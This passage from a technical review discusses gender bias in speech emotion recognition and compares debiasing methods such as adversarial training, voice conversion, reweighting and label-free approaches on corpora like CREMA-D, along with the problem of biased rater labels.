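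Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further. They prove that if two groups have different shares of an outcome, features cannot have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each outcome, and still carry information about the outcome. The identity above shows why for a single decision. If all three gaps are zero and p_w differs from p_m, then TPR_m must equal FPR_m, which means that the system calls sad and other clips sad equally often. They also give a limit for systems that are only approximately fair:

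|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) / |p_w − p_m|

Both gaps are absolute values here. In the skewed training set, a system whose true and false positive rates for sadness differ by 0.6 must have gaps that add up to at least 0.28. In the test set, where the shares of sad clips are 6.9% and 7.1%, the minimum is 0.001. So these theorems don't rule out a system that is both accurate and fair on the test speakers. The conflict comes from the skew planted in the training set, and an adversary might do less harm on an ordinary corpus.

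Gorrostieta and colleagues avoided part of this problem by aiming for equalised odds. Their adversary receives only the predicted activation and the true label, low or high:

gender guess = w₁s + w₂sy + w₃s(1 − y) + b

where s is the prediction squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, y is 1 for high activation and 0 for low, and training sets the weights. Because the adversary already has the label, the system should lose only information about gender that the label does not contain. They also subtract from each training step the part that would help the adversary. Even so, the results varied widely with the random seed and the settings, and the CCC gap overshot from −0.234 to +0.072. A method that can turn a deficit for women into a deficit for men is a poor instrument for finding out how much gender information contributed to the original gap.

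### Is gender information harmful or useful?

Adversarial training has worked better in a related task, detecting depression and post-traumatic stress disorder from speech. *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) reports that it raised F1 by up to 13.29 points, but a higher F1 does not by itself mean a smaller gap between women and men.

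Researchers have also tried the opposite, teaching an emotion system to recognise gender as a side task. If gender information were only a harmful shortcut, this training should make emotion recognition worse on new data. Kim, Englebienne and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Speech Emotion Recognition "in the wild"*, found that the side task improved emotion recognition across corpora, especially when the system also learned whether the speech was natural or acted. In *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Multi-Task Learning and Dynamic Feature Fusion* (2025), gender classification as the only side task lowered accuracy on recordings from other sources, but the best system combined gender classification with speech recognition and speaker verification. Whether gender information helps seems to depend on what else the system learns.

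The add-on for WavLM by Shamsaie and Modarressi keeps gender information but tries to separate it from the rest. It has one output each for the text, the voice and the speaking style, and trains them with:

loss = sum of the three outputs' own losses + λ × overlap between their subspaces

Each output's own loss pulls together clips that share a text, a voice or a style. With the add-on, the embeddings distinguished voices slightly better than before (0.86 instead of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the gender gap in recall on CREMA-D shrank by more than half. This suggests that detectable gender is not enough to cause a gap, and that how a system uses gender information matters more than whether it has any. But Shamsaie and Modarressi also balanced the voices in training, which may explain part of the improvement.

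### Giving the same emotion other voices

*CO-VADA* tries to break the link between voice and emotion in the training data. It uses voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker while keeping the words and, ideally, the emotion. The steps are:

1. Train a first classifier and stop early, when it has probably learned only the most common patterns.
2. Within each emotion, rank the clips by how well this classifier recognises them.
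3. Pair each easy clip with a hard one at random, and give the easy clip the voice of the hard one.
4. Keep the easy clip's label, add the converted clip to the training set and train a new classifier.

The method assumes that easy clips follow the dominant pattern, such as happiness in a woman's voice, while hard clips have less typical voices. It needs no gender labels. *CO-VADA* tests the method's parts separately on CREMA-D, again at a skew of about 1:20, to see how much each contributes.

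| Training | Macro-F1 | TPR gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| More weight on hard clips, no conversion | 0.659 | 0.259 | 0.097 |
| Conversion with random pairs | 0.652 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| Conversion from easy to hard clips | 0.653 | 0.233 | 0.082 |

Conversion accounts for most of the improvement. Choosing easy and hard clips lowered the gap by another 0.007, but this could be noise, because the gap varied between 0.227 and 0.247 depending on the share of clips counted as easy or hard.

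Five sixths of the TPR gap remained, perhaps because both clips in a pair have the same emotion, so the new voices come from a group with nearly the same skew. One training set has 102 happy clips from women and five from men. Even if all five of the men's clips were among the hard clips, only about one converted clip in eleven would have a man's voice, and men's share of the happy clips would rise from 5% to about 7%. Clips with a few votes for happiness also count, so the real share may be somewhat higher. The method makes the voices more varied but hardly changes how strongly a woman's voice predicts happiness.

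The results by emotion fit this. The gap for happiness barely changed, from 0.379 to 0.374, while the gaps for fear, disgust and neutral speech fell by about 0.05. A stronger test would convert women's happy clips into men's voices until both genders had the same number of happy clips. Raters would have to judge the converted clips again, as with pitch-shifted clips.

### When nobody knows the speakers' gender

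Reweighting needs a gender label for every training clip. Five of the methods in *EMO-Debias* do without. One of them, learning from failure, trains two networks side by side. The first uses a loss that favours clips it already recognises:

loss of the first network = (1 − p^0.7) / 0.7

where p is the probability it gives the correct emotion. Compared with the usual loss, a clip with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence and a clip with p = 0.1 only 20%. This network should therefore pick up easy shortcuts. The second network gives each clip the weight

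weight = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' ordinary losses on the clip. If the first network finds a clip easy (L₁ = 0.2, L₂ = 0.8), its weight is 0.2. If the first network fails on it (L₁ = 2.0, L₂ = 0.5), its weight is 0.8.

With WavLM, this lowered the TPR gap by only 0.01 on each corpus. The method works only if the clips that contradict the gender pattern are also the hard ones. In emotion recognition, a clip can be hard simply because the speaker expressed little emotion or the raters disagreed. Low-variance regularisation, which pulls clips with the same emotion towards a common centre, did better on CREMA-D, where the gap fell to 0.21. But on MSP-Podcast with XLSR, it widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.25.

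*Mitigating Subgroup Disparities* instead estimates the missing labels. One method uses a pretrained gender detector, which was right for 94.4% of the CREMA-D clips, to predict them. The other sorts the clips into 16 clusters of similar voices and treats each cluster as a group. The table gives the TPR gap between women and men, which was 0.278 with ordinary training.

| Remedy | True labels | Predicted labels | Clusters |
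|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.201 |
| Reweighting | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.237 |
| Worst group | 0.199 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Worst group, adjusted for size | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.223 |

Every remedy worked best with true gender labels, which suggests that gender balance itself caused part of the improvement. If any regrouping of the clips had helped equally, the clusters should have worked just as well.

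The gender detector is 94.4% accurate overall, but its "female" labels are much less reliable when most clips come from men. One training set has 1,080 neutral clips from men and 54 from women. If the detector errs equally often for both, it labels about 60 of the men's clips and 51 of the women's as female, so more than half of the neutral clips labeled female come from men. In a less skewed corpus, fewer clips would be mislabeled as belonging to the smaller group.

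The clusters also reduced gaps between racial groups by an average of 17% and between age groups by an average of 13%. They probably capture several properties of a voice at once, which is useful in practice but makes them a weaker test of gender as a cause.

These results don't independently confirm those of *EMO-Debias* or *CO-VADA*. All three papers report the same CREMA-D baseline, and their author lists overlap.

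### Scored against the same labels

Most of these remedies do not change the raters' labels, and all the gaps above depend on those labels. As *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out, many fairness measures assume the labels are true, and papers that mention possible label bias rarely measure it. Gorrostieta and colleagues state that they did not examine the annotation.

Suppose 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are sad, but raters also label ten other women sad by mistake. Measured against the raters' labels, a system that finds exactly the 40 sad speakers has a recall of 1 for men and 0.67 for women. A penalty on this gap would push the system to call those ten women sad as well, so the gap would close because the system had learned the raters' mistake.

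*ABCFair* (2024) compares fairness methods on school performance data with both biased and unbiased labels, and shows that the choice of labels can change which method looks best. The methods with the better balance of accuracy and fairness on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Fairer systems were also more accurate on the unbiased labels, whereas fairness seemed to reduce accuracy on the biased ones. Likewise, when debiasing lowers an emotion recognition system's accuracy, part of the drop could reflect less agreement with biased raters.

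Researchers could run a similar check on CREMA-D by also scoring systems against the emotions the actors intended. This standard is imperfect, since an actor may perform sadness badly. But if reweighting narrowed the gap on the raters' labels and widened it on the intended emotions, it would be hard to say that reweighting had made the system fairer.
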